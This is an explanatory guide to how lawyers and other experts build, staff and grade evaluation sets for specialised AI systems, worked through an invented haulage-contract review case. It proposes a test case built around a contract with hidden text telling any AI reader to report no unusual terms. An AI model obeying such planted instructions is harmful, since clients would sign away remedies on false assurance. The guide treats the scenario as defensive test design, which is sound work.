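# How domain experts should build and review evaluation sets for specialised AI systems

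## What an evaluation set is and why specialised fields need experts to make one

An evaluation set is a collection of test cases, with rules for judging the answers, that people use to find out how well an AI system does a particular kind of work. They use the results to decide, for example, whether a hospital should adopt the system or whether a new version is better than the old one. In programming, the judging can be largely automated, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Such a check is seldom possible in law, medicine, finance and much of science. Work in these fields ends in a memo, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and more than one answer may be acceptable. Someone without training in the field often cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one written in the same confident tone. Judging these answers therefore requires a domain expert, meaning a person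 who has trained in the field and practises in it, such as a lawyer or a physician.

### The parts of an evaluation set

The smallest unit is the test case: one task, with its instructions and whatever documents the system needs to carry it out. Take an invented law firm with an assistant that reviews commercial contracts for the firm's clients. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great mass of text to produce text of its own. In one test case the client is a food manufacturer, about to sign a three-year agreement with a haulage company that will deliver its goods to supermarkets for £80,000 a month. The source documents are the 40-page agreement and its four schedules. The instruction reads like a partner's note to a junior: we act for the customer; what can it recover if the haulier performs badly, and what should it negotiate before signing?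 The assistant produces this:

> Clause 14.2 caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, about £960,000. Clause 14.3 excludes indirect losses. Neither limit applies to fraud (clause 14.4). The cap is within the usual commercial range, but we recommend asking for 150% of a year's fees, and for an express right to recover any charges that supermarkets impose for late stock.

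The answer describes clause 14 correctly and sounds sensible, but it misses a sentence in Schedule 3, which sets the delivery targets. The sentence, in the sixth paragraph, makes "service credits" the customer's sole and exclusive remedy for late or missed deliveries and limits them to 5% of the month's fee. The client can therefore recover at most £4,000 a month for the failure it is most likely to suffer, and the £960,000 cap has no effect. A lay reader who checked the answer against clause 14 would find nothing wrong, but a commercial lawyer would look for that wording because schedules of service levels are a usual place to find it.

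For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a legal document. The lawyers break the answer into separate assertions, check each one against the source, set aside those that are true but irrelevant, and then look for anything critical that the answer left out. Lay readers fall short at the last step, the only one that starts from the document instead of the answer. A real example in the paper resembles the haulage case. A model summarising the payment terms of a services agreement correctly gave the 45-day deadline for invoices but omitted that late payment could lead to suspension of the services. The answers in the paper's test data were typically free of factual error more than 90% of the time, so a check for false statements alone would have passed nearly all of them.

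To mark the haulage case, the firm needs something to mark against. One option is a reference answer, which an expert writes or approves and which serves as the standard for other answers. Another is a rubric, a list of criteria for this one test case, each of which an answer either meets or does not. The two often go together. A short rubric for the haulage case might look like this:

| Criterion | The assistant's answer |
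|---|---|
| States that clause 14 caps liability at twelve months' fees, about £960,000 | Met |
| States that the customer cannot recover indirect losses | Met |
| Identifies that Schedule 3 makes service credits the sole remedy for late or missed deliveries | Not met |
| Works out that the credits come to at most £4,000 a month | Not met |
| Advises the client to have the sole-remedy wording removed or narrowed before signing | Not met |

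The score is the number or verdict that results from the marking. Here it could be two out of five, or a fail under all-pass grading, which counts a task as done only if the answer meets every criterion. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend that rule for legal work in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". Either way, the score depends on who wrote the criteria. Someone who had read only clause 14 would have written only the first two rows, and the same answer would have earned full marks.

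The grader is the person or software that applies the rubric. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, lists three kinds: ordinary code, language models and people. Code is fast and cheap but brittle. A program that searched the assistant's answer for "£4,000" would fail a correct answer that gave the figure as five per cent of one month's fee. Measuring how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer has a similar weakness. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that has the astronauts landing on Mars but repeats so many phrases from the correct summary that it outscores an accurate paraphrase. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that the model whose case analyses overlapped most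 with the reference texts also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. A language model that grades another system's answers, called an automated judge, handles free text better than code does, but it must be calibrated against human graders, so experts are still needed.

A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so testers often give it the same case several times. Anthropic calculates that an assistant that passes a case on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of passing it three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The 42% figure is more relevant to a firm whose clients expect a correct review every time.

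### Public benchmarks and private release tests

Some evaluation sets are for comparing models. The organisers of a public benchmark run many models on the same cases and publish the results, usually as a ranking, which a firm can use to decide which models deserve a closer look. Other sets are for testing one system, so that a firm can decide whether to release a version of its assistant to its lawyers, or whether to let engineers change the model or its instructions. This kind of private release test needs cases that resemble the firm's own work and a pass mark that the firm sets beforehand. A model's rank hardly matters here, because the top model may still miss sole-remedy clauses and the fifth-placed model may be good enough.

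Public benchmarks also often lack the detail of a particular use, and a model may already have seen their cases in its training data, as Rudd and colleagues at Google point out. The second problem, called contamination, inflates the score in a way that can't be detected from the score alone. Rudd and colleagues recommend a separate set, ideally private, of material that dates from after the model's training ended. The firm also has reason to keep some cases from its own engineers, as a held-out set. An engineer who has seen the haulage case can add an instruction to read Schedule 3, and the assistant will then pass that case but remain just as likely to overlook a buried clause elsewhere.

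Keeping a benchmark's cases private is not enough to make it a release test. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) compares models on 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms. The tasks represent legal work in general, across 24 practice areas, so a firm that mainly reviews haulage contracts would learn only a little from them about its own assistant.

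Once a version is in use, the firm can also use the private set to check whether a change has broken anything that worked. Anthropic separates these regression tests, in which a team re-runs a fixed set of cases after a change, from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate so that there is something to improve. The pass rate on regression tests should be close to 100%. Suppose the firm moves its assistant to a newer model and the share of cases passed rises from 81% to 86%, while the haulage case and six others that used to pass now fail. The higher score would count as progress on a leaderboard, but the firm may well hold the change back until a lawyer has looked at the seven failures.

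Public benchmarks can still be useful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about draft guidance, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. A small law practice that cannot spare a lawyer to build an evaluation set may have to start with a public benchmark.

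### From fixed answers to legal work product

Legal benchmarks began with questions that have one right answer, largely because a computer can mark those exactly and cheaply. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such test, called CaseHOLD. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a summary in brackets of its holding, the legal rule the court applied to the facts. The researchers cut out the summary and asked the model to pick it from five candidates. Software chose the four wrong candidates for their similarity to the right one, leaving out any that were too similar to tell apart. This produced 53,137 questions without a lawyer having to write any. A law student who tried the test got 94% right.

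In the same year, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) combined seven existing datasets, including CaseHOLD, into one standard comparison, *LexGLUE*. They complained that legal technology companies issued many press releases about their products' performance but that almost no independent evaluation existed. They simplified the tasks to make the comparison easy to run. For example, one dataset sorted contract paragraphs into some 12,500 categories, and they kept only the hundred most frequent.

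Lawyers took a larger part in LegalBench. The prototype, *LegalBench* (2022), started from the premise that lawyers are "best positioned" to identify tasks that measure legal reasoning. The full version (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contained 162 tasks, many of which legal professionals had designed or coded by hand. Of these, 112 required a choice between two labels, and only seven required free text. In a typical item, the model reads a single contract clause and decides whether it gives one party the right to audit the other. Guha and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks have objectively correct answers and so do not help with questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". The first tasks also avoided long documents, because most models of the time could process only a few pages.

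In the haulage case, the hard part of the job was finding paragraph 6 of Schedule 3 among 40 pages and four schedules. A question in the LegalBench style would skip that step by showing the assistant the paragraph and asking whether it limits the customer's remedies, which the assistant would very likely answer correctly. Nagl cites evidence from examinations that fixed-answer tests measure a different skill. With help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, law students rose 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve on essays.

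According to Nagl, the leading legal benchmarks have moved since 2025 to open-ended tasks, each with its own rubric. Experts write or at least seed the rubrics, and an automated judge usually applies them. The rubrics require considerable expert writing. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, has 12,337 rubric items, about 19 per task.

Court results can't replace expert judgement of a brief's quality, because in employment cases an ordinary brief for the employer will often beat an excellent one for the employee. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) studied 444 American employment cases in which one side had asked for summary judgment, a ruling that disposes of a case without a trial. Employers filed 98% of the motions, and judges granted 76% of them. A prediction that ignored the text of a brief and used only whether it came from the side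 filing or opposing the motion scored 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this imbalance arises because the study left out split rulings, many of them partial victories for employees. The rest comes from the law, since an employer need only defeat one element of a claim, while an employee who seeks summary judgment must put every element beyond dispute.

Tippett and colleagues found that a brief's citations helped to predict the result, but they warn that abundant citations may reflect a strong case or a well-funded lawyer as much as skill. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *JudgmentBench* that a grading method that agreed with the courts might only reflect the facts of the case or the judge. The haulage contract has no court result to consult, and may never have one.

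### The decisions that need expertise

Making an evaluation set requires expert judgment at three points. The first is deciding what to test, which for the law firm means knowing that buried remedy clauses cost clients money and misnumbered headings do not. The second is deciding what counts as a good answer. Nagl stresses that a rubric fixes this decision in advance and establishes who is accountable for it, which a grader's overall impression cannot do. The third is deciding whether a given output meets the standard.

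Different people can make these decisions. At the firm, the partner who hears the clients' complaints might choose the cases, a specialist in logistics contracts might write the criteria, and associates might do the marking. Whoever approves a rubric doesn't have to be the one who drafts it. Under German examination law, each examiner sets the standard for a task and must apply it to every script, but Nagl argues that a model may draft the rubric, provided the examiner reviews and adopts it.

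Dividing the work saves the time of scarce specialists, because a marker can apply a good criterion without having the knowledge needed to write it. An associate who would never have thought to open Schedule 3 can still check whether an answer mentions it. This no longer works when an answer makes a point that the specialist did not foresee, for instance that a court might refuse to enforce the sole-remedy wording because it is unreasonable. Because the rubric does not cover that point, the associate must know enough law to judge it, or know to ask somebody who does.

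## Choosing the experts and dividing the work among them

Building and using an evaluation set involves six roles, but one person usually fills more than one of them. When an associate finds a gap in the rubric, the person they ask about it needs the authority to decide how to resolve it.

The case author chooses or writes a test case, gathers its documents and drafts the criteria. The second reviewer works through the same case from the documents alone and then compares findings with the author. The grader marks the system's answers. When two of these people can't agree about a case, the adjudicator decides it. The owner of the standard signs off the whole set and answers the general question behind such disputes, for example whether an answer is fit to send to a client if it finds the sole-remedy clause but gets the £4,000 wrong. The engineer runs the tests, keeps the records and reports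 the scores.

In a small team, one person will usually be both owner and adjudicator. An author can also grade, at least at first, because marking a few real answers soon shows which criteria need rewording. The second reviewer has to be someone other than the author. Anthropic considers a test case good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, and an author can't check that by rereading their own work. If the firm can manage it, the engineer who runs the held-out cases should not be one of those who change the assistant.

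After several attempts, Anthropic settled on having a dedicated team handle the testing software while domain experts and product teams write most of the cases and run them. It also encourages salespeople and customer managers to submit cases. At the law firm, someone in client relations could well report that a client lost money on late deliveries, but a lawyer would still have to say what advice would have been right.

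### One expert or a panel

*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality. That person can take advice from colleagues, but nobody has to meet to reconcile conflicting grades. Hamel Husain, who runs the site, had argued earlier that one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent (reported in Willison, 2024). Large organisations and products that serve several fields or cultures are exceptions, but a team that thinks it needs five experts to judge one exchange should ask whether its product is too broad.

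*Building a Domain-Native AI Organization* (Lovejoy, 2026) makes a similar case on grounds of accountability. Lovejoy, a doctor who became an AI engineer, describes a company with two senior clinicians and no clear rule about who had the last word. Both mostly gave advice, and work on quality went slowly. Both left after about a year, taking with them what they had learned about the product's failures. Neither Husain nor Lovejoy reports data comparing the two arrangements, so this is advice from experience.

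An evaluation set that relies on one expert takes on that person's blind spots and tastes. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* warns that an automated judge built on one expert's grades will inherit the expert's biases. Even well-qualified people can have large biases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising, then worked alone, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. Only about 27% of the variation in the scores came from real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement between the raters and from error.

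The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response marks the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

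Both standards are defensible, and the strict psychiatrist was almost perfectly consistent. A company that hired only that psychiatrist would have concluded that nearly every response fell short on boundaries, while one that hired only the lenient psychiatrist would have found little wrong. Neither company could have learned from its scores that another qualified psychiatrist would disagree.

Averaging does not solve this, because a 4 and a 2 average to a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues would therefore keep the disagreement in the data. That may suit a researcher, but a firm has to decide whether to release its assistant. A panel is probably most useful at the start, when two or three experts can separately grade the same few answers and find out where their standards differ. The owner then picks a standard and writes it into the rubric. The strict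 and the lenient psychiatrist would very likely agree on whether an answer meets a criterion such as "reminds the user that it is not a professional". They might still disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, and the owner would decide whether to include it.

It is hard to say how far the psychiatrists' figures apply to law, because only three raters took part, they saw isolated replies, and they used broad five-point scales, which leave more room for taste than a criterion written for one case. In the haulage case, I expect any two commercial lawyers to agree that Schedule 3 matters but disagree about whether 150% of a year's fees is a sensible opening demand.

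A team that can't afford a panel can use cheaper checks. Chrome for Developers suggests that a second expert check a small part of the first expert's grades, and that the team stop and fix the rubric if the two disagree. An expert working alone can re-grade a random tenth of the answers a week later, without looking at the earlier grades. This will show whether the expert grades consistently, but not whether the standard they apply is correct.

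### What experts, lay users and models contribute

Even a well-chosen expert overlooks things that other people notice easily. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and language models wrote for the same tasks in August 2024. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had previously seen a dietitian or worked with a tutor. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

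Each field had three tasks. The dietitians' tasks, for example, dealt with a choice of breakfast cereal, a diet for someone with Crohn's disease and a weight-loss plan. Participants first read only the instruction a chatbot would receive and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three chatbot answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria. The models went through the same two steps.

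The experts' criteria drew on knowledge that was not in the instruction. One dietitian required that any recommended cereal have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Dietitians also wanted the chatbot to ask about the person's history and preferences. Before seeing any answers, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. Lay users cared more about cost, plain language, headings and bullet points. The models' criteria mostly restated the task, for example by requiring "clear, actionable dietary advice" suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

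After reading the answers, both groups of people added criteria for what was wrong or missing. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, so a dietitian added a criterion that ruled both out. The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in the answers and missed the problem. Some contradicted the experts. For one mathematics task, a teacher wanted the chatbot to stop after the first hint, while a model added a criterion for a breakdown of the next steps.

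The answers influenced the experts too. Dietitians had written no criteria about layout or ease of understanding, but after seeing the answers they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Some of these additions were useful, because the dietitians had forgotten the reader. But all three groups also began to focus on features that happened to be in the answers, and the average number of criteria they wrote for follow-up questions fell to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones.

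They propose a staged workflow:

1. Experts write criteria from the task alone, before anyone shows them an answer. A model can check that the criteria cover everything in the instruction and help to turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can mark.
2. If the budget allows, the experts return once there are answers, to look slowly for errors and omissions instead of giving quick overall scores.
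3. Lay users add criteria for clarity and presentation while they are trying out the product, which costs little because most teams run such trials anyway.

In the haulage case, the logistics specialist would read the agreement and the partner's note and write the criteria before opening the assistant's answer. If the specialist read the answer first, they might take its tidy account of clause 14 to be what the task was about.

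Nobody has yet tried the workflow on a live project, and Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the experts' criteria led to more reliable grades. The finding about models is the most likely to be out of date, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately gave them minimal instructions. The risk that seeing the answers early will narrow an expert's criteria does not depend on the models' age.

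### Experts in a working team

The workflow also assumes that experts have the time and understand what the team wants from them. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person team for twelve weeks, from June to August 2025, and found that both were limited. The team was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching, and worked with domain experts who were consultants at a private American university's teaching centre. Szymanski joined the team as a participant, observed it for 70.8 hours and interviewed developers and experts towards the end.

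The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, both to train the chatbot and to compare its answers against. They gave this up because lecturers confide in the consultants, and being recorded might have changed what the lecturers said or kept them away. Next they staged and recorded four conversations, but the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning and did not read like exchanges with a chatbot. Finally they built a simulator, a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer it in writing. This produced more than 130 dialogues. The developers judged that too few for training, so they had software generate 1,000 more on the same pattern, but they did not have time to check these directly.

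The simulator let the experts work when they liked, but it tired them. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting because the problems kept repeating. This expert looked for the more interesting problems to stay engaged, so boredom partly determined which problems the data covered. The same expert would have preferred speaking to typing.

Writing criteria was harder still. The developers drafted some from online advice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts had to improve the criteria that an automated judge would use to grade the chatbot, but several kept describing how they wanted the chatbot to behave. One said that it took a while to work out "what we were actually doing". Another wanted to see the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with experience. The experts could see where the automated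 judge's scores differed from their own, but they couldn't change a criterion and see how the score changed, so most of their changes were small edits to the wording.

The team asked experts to grade whole conversations and give a reason for each rating, but the task proved too tedious. Within a few weeks, the developers who had built the chatbot took over the grading, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. The technical lead also said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, the criterion might not be important. Dropping such a criterion makes sense when comparing two models, but in a release test it could remove the check that the assistant still reads the schedules, just because the current version always does.

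The experts also worried about where their knowledge would end up. One mentioned giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks", and several said they would have been less comfortable doing this for a company than for their own university. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that consent forms should state whether a team will use contributions for training, evaluation or deployment, and that contributors might receive acknowledgement or authorship as well as an hourly fee. They studied one university team, with an observer embedded in it, so the details may differ elsewhere. But a firm can easily send out the criteria a week before a workshop, let the lawyers try their changes live, and keep grading sessions short and varied.

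### Matching the expert to the task

A professional title is a poor guide to who can judge a particular task. Lovejoy gives the example of medical coding, which turns patient records into standard codes for billing. A doctor who has never done it does not know how it goes wrong. As a product spreads, the original expert may also no longer be the right person to judge all of its output. At Tandem, a company whose software writes up doctors' consultations, one doctor at first reviewed the notes and corrected the instructions to the model. As the company grew, other doctors took charge of their own specialties and countries.

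Legal expertise is similarly split by jurisdiction and practice area. Harvey's *Scaling AI Evaluation Through Expertise* (2025) lists this split as one of the limits of expert review because it adds cost and complexity. If English law governs the haulage agreement, an American lawyer could find the sole-remedy sentence but might not know the English rules that let a court strike it down as unreasonable. An English employment lawyer might know those rules but not think to look in the schedules.

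Seniority matters more for writing criteria than for marking answers. Grupen and colleagues intended their rubrics to reflect the scrutiny that work receives from a partner or client, so someone who regularly corrects other lawyers' drafts is well suited to writing them. A very senior partner who no longer reads schedules may be a worse choice than a lawyer five years qualified who regularly reads them.

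Clients can judge some things better than their lawyers can, but they can't judge whether the advice is right. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from language models above answers from therapists on every dimension, while therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. The participants still preferred to get help from a human therapist. A logistics manager at the food manufacturer could judge whether the assistant's advice is clear enough to act on before a negotiation, but could not tell that it had missed Schedule 3.

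### Consent and conflicts of interest

The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, had more reason than the teaching consultants to ask who would receive their work. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It also had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing when it explained the arrangement. Many contributors did not know this, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

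The complaint came from a contractor, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Epoch's associate director apologised, saying that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. By Epoch's later account, however, the contract restricted public mention of OpenAI but would have let Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was paying. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In a statement on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch accepted that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part" of the deal. Before starting, a lawyer who writes cases for a vendor should ask for written confirmation of who pays, who will own the cases, who can see the answers, and whether anyone may train a model on them.

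Readers of the scores also need those facts, because OpenAI had access to most of a test that people would use to judge its models. In law, Harvey designed the tasks and rubrics of its Legal Agent Benchmark, published it, and uses it to evaluate its own products. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey's team, in consultation with its research partners, therefore decided what good legal work looks like. LawNext suggests reading the benchmark with the vendor's position in mind, but does not consider it unreliable for that reason.

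The choice of criteria has a large effect under all-pass grading. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside company's run of the benchmark's held-out tasks, the leading model met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. So a few criteria per task decide most of the result. A vendor can benefit from this without cheating, because its lawyers will naturally write criteria for the problems they know, which are also the problems they built the product to handle.

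Outside testing helps with part of the problem. Vals AI found and fixed a bug that had kept the automated judges from seeing tracked changes in Word documents. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. One such criterion is enough to make every model fail a task, so the 17 could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. But Vals still uses Harvey's tasks and rubrics, so its run doesn't test Harvey's view of good legal work.

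Even an independent test may let vendors choose which parts include their tools. For Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, Harvey opted into six of seven tasks. LexisNexis's Lexis+AI was initially being evaluated, but the company withdrew it from the sections the report covers. Readers can't tell whether a tool is absent because it did badly or for some other reason.

Inside the law firm, the partner who argued for buying the assistant and the engineers who maintain it have a similar conflict of interest. Hiding which version wrote an answer removes some of the temptation. When Harvey's experts compare two answers, they see them without names and in random order. The vendor can supply test results, but the firm's own lawyers should write and mark the cases the firm uses to decide on a release. For the haulage case and others like it, the firm could divide the work as follows, with a client as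 an occasional reader.

| Role | Who at the firm | May also act as | Should not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the standard | The commercial partner who hears clients' complaints | Adjudicator | The vendor, or the partner who argued for buying the assistant |
| Case author | The logistics specialist, working from the partner's list of problems | Grader in the first rounds | Second reviewer of the same case |
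| Second reviewer | Another commercial lawyer who practises under the law governing the contract | Grader of other cases | Anyone who has seen the author's answer |
| Grader | Two associates, working separately | Second reviewer of simpler cases | An engineer who works on the assistant |
| Adjudicator | The same commercial partner, or a colleague if the partner wrote the case | Owner of the standard | One of the two people who disagree |
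| Engineer who runs the tests | A member of the technical staff who does not change the assistant | Keeper of the held-out set | Grader |
| Client reader | A logistics manager at a client, for clarity and usefulness only | No other role | Judge of whether the law is right |

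## Choosing and writing the test cases

The law firm partner responsible for the standard can start with two lists, one of the tasks that lawyers bring to the assistant and one of the mistakes that have hurt clients. The first list comes from usage logs. If the assistant is too new to have logs, a few associates can spend a fortnight noting each contract task they would have given it. The second list comes from complaints, negligence claims and the partner's memory.

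The two lists will probably look quite different. Say two lawyers sort 200 requests picked at random from the last three months. They find that two fifths are look-ups, such as the notice period for ending a contract, and they rate 85% of the 200 as routine. Hardly any complaints concern look-ups, because the lawyer who asked can check the answer in a minute.

### The coverage table

The firm next decides how many cases to write for each task. A coverage table sets out the task types, their difficulty and the consequence of an error, so that gaps show up before anyone has written a case. This one divides 100 cases:

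| Task | Share of requests | What a serious error could do | Routine cases | Difficult cases | Rare or dangerous cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact or clause | 40% | Little, as the lawyer can check quickly | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Review a whole contract for one side | 20% | The client signs away a remedy | 10 | 12 | 14 | 36 |
| Compare a draft with an earlier version | 15% | A harmful change goes unnoticed | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
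| Redraft a clause | 15% | The new wording fails in a dispute | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Summarise a contract for the client | 10% | The client misses a deadline | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 100% | | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

Whole-contract reviews make up a fifth of the requests but get 36 cases, because a missed term can be expensive and few lawyers will reread 40 pages to look for one. A case counts as difficult if the answer depends on several documents or on conflicting clauses. The lawyers should decide this from the documents before they see any of the assistant's answers, so that they don't label a case difficult just because the current version gets it wrong.

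The column on consequences should cover more than wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists six kinds of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, unstable behaviour after updates, and misuse. Each kind needs its own tests. For the firm, an out-of-scope test case might be a question about the deal's tax treatment, which the assistant should decline to answer.

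The same kind of table can expose gaps in an existing set. *InclusionMed* (2026) used language models to label 1,034 tasks from five medical benchmarks. Diagnosis and assessment accounted for 386 of them and follow-up care for only seven. Of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country, 318 were set in the United States. A British hospital that wanted a system for follow-up care would learn very little from the combined score.

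### Drawing cases from real work

The firm should draw the 70 routine and difficult cases at random within each row of the table, because lawyers asked to suggest good examples tend to remember the strange matters and the disasters.

The author then has to cut each case back to the information the assistant would have had at the time. The file of a past matter often contains the answer, in the partner's letter of advice or in a margin comment that reads "watch Schedule 3". *InclusionMed* includes a test of 312 diagnostic cases adapted from published hospital case reports. The cases omit the final diagnosis, the pathology findings, the experts' discussion and any phrase in the patient's history that gave the diagnosis away.

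Other imperfections should stay in the cases if they occur in real work, such as crooked scans from clients or vague instructions from partners. But each case needs to specify which side the firm acts for, which law governs the contract and the date of the advice, because a correct answer may depend on all three.

### Adding rare and dangerous cases

A random sample will contain very few cases of the rarest problems, if any. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they are challenging.

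For the law firm, the 30 added cases might include a price increase buried in a definition, or a change the other side made with tracking switched off. Another could be a draft from the other side with hidden text instructing any AI reader to report no unusual terms.

Altering a real contract is an easy way to make such cases. If the author removes the sole-remedy sentence from the haulage agreement, the £960,000 cap becomes relevant. An assistant that warns about service credits in every contract would pass the original case and fail this one.

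An expert has to check each alteration, because the remaining details can still imply a deleted fact. For *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, researchers deleted facts from invented patient records to create some claims that nobody could decide from the information given. Two nurse practitioners and a physician noticed that this failed for palliative treatments. Only patients with recurrent or metastatic cancer receive those, so the treatment's name revealed the deleted fact. Someone writing test cases about contracts could make the same mistake by deleting the governing-law clause from an agreement between two English companies for deliveries in England, because most lawyers would still apply English law.

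### Removing confidential material

The firm's duty of confidentiality applies to client contracts even when it shares them with its own technical team. A lawyer who already has access to the file should check that the client's terms allow this use at all, and disguise the case before any engineer sees it.

The lawyer needs to change more than the names, because prices, dates and unusual commercial terms can also identify a deal, and Word files contain comments, earlier drafts and authors' names. Blacking everything out would protect the client but spoil the test, so the lawyer needs to invent details that are consistent with each other. For example, if the haulage fee changes from £80,000 to £90,000 a month, the cap has to become £1,080,000 and the maximum service credit £4,500.

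A colleague who worked on the original deal can then try to recognise it. If they succeed, writing a fresh contract around the same trap is safer. The second reviewer should see the case only after these steps, since any of the changes might have altered the right answer.

Access to the test cases still matters after they are written. Harvey stores its evaluation data apart from its main product and sorts it into public, confidential and restricted tiers. Staff can see overall scores without seeing the documents behind them.

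### What each source over-represents

Usage logs over-represent the work that lawyers already trust the assistant to do. An associate who got a poor contract review in March may stop asking for reviews, which would make reviews look unimportant in April's logs. User feedback, such as complaints and thumbs-down ratings, has the opposite fault. Rudd and colleagues warn that it leans towards bad experiences.

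Past matters over-represent the problems that somebody noticed. If a lawyer overlooked a sole-remedy sentence in a contract and no delivery was ever late, the file records no problem, and a test case marked against that file would penalise an assistant for correctly flagging the sentence. Published cases are even more selective. *LiveClin*, a medical benchmark, draws on 1,407 recent peer-reviewed case reports, and journals have little reason to publish ordinary cases of common illnesses such as flu.

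Invented scenarios can cover work that leaves few usable records. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties produced 7,606 scenarios from front-line practice. The weakness of invented cases is that they are tidier than real ones. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* uses 60 original cases, written partly to avoid overlap with existing sources and checked to ensure that each came down to a single point of judgement. The median scenario was 18 words long. That makes answers easy to compare, but in practice a doctor has to pick out the dilemma from many other details.

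Test cases from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, over-represent the weaknesses of the version they attacked. This makes comparisons unfair to that version, because nobody has searched as hard for the other version's weaknesses. Red teaming can also create a false impression of progress, because some cases added after a single failure will pass on the next run even if the system hasn't improved.

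Model-generated documents contain more standard wording and have a neater structure than real ones. A model asked for a 40-page haulage agreement may well put every limit on liability under the heading "Limitation of liability", which would remove the difficulty the firm wants to test. Generated documents cost little and avoid some privacy problems, but Rudd and colleagues say they need careful human oversight. One sensible approach is to have a model draft the routine pages while a lawyer writes the difficult passage and decides where to put it.

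### Why a score on hard cases is not a failure rate

Suppose the assistant passes 36 of the 40 routine cases, 18 of the 30 difficult ones and 12 of the 30 rare or dangerous ones. Its overall score is 66%, which understates how well it does on the firm's usual work, because the test set has a much larger share of hard cases than the firm's lawyers meet. In the sorting exercise, 85% of real requests were routine and 15% were difficult. Weighting the pass rates for those two groups (90% and 60%) by these shares gives 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 86%. (A fuller calculation would also weight by task.) The rare or dangerous cases have to be left out of this sum, because nobody knows how often they occur. The firm should report their 40% pass rate separately and treat the failures as a list of problems to fix.

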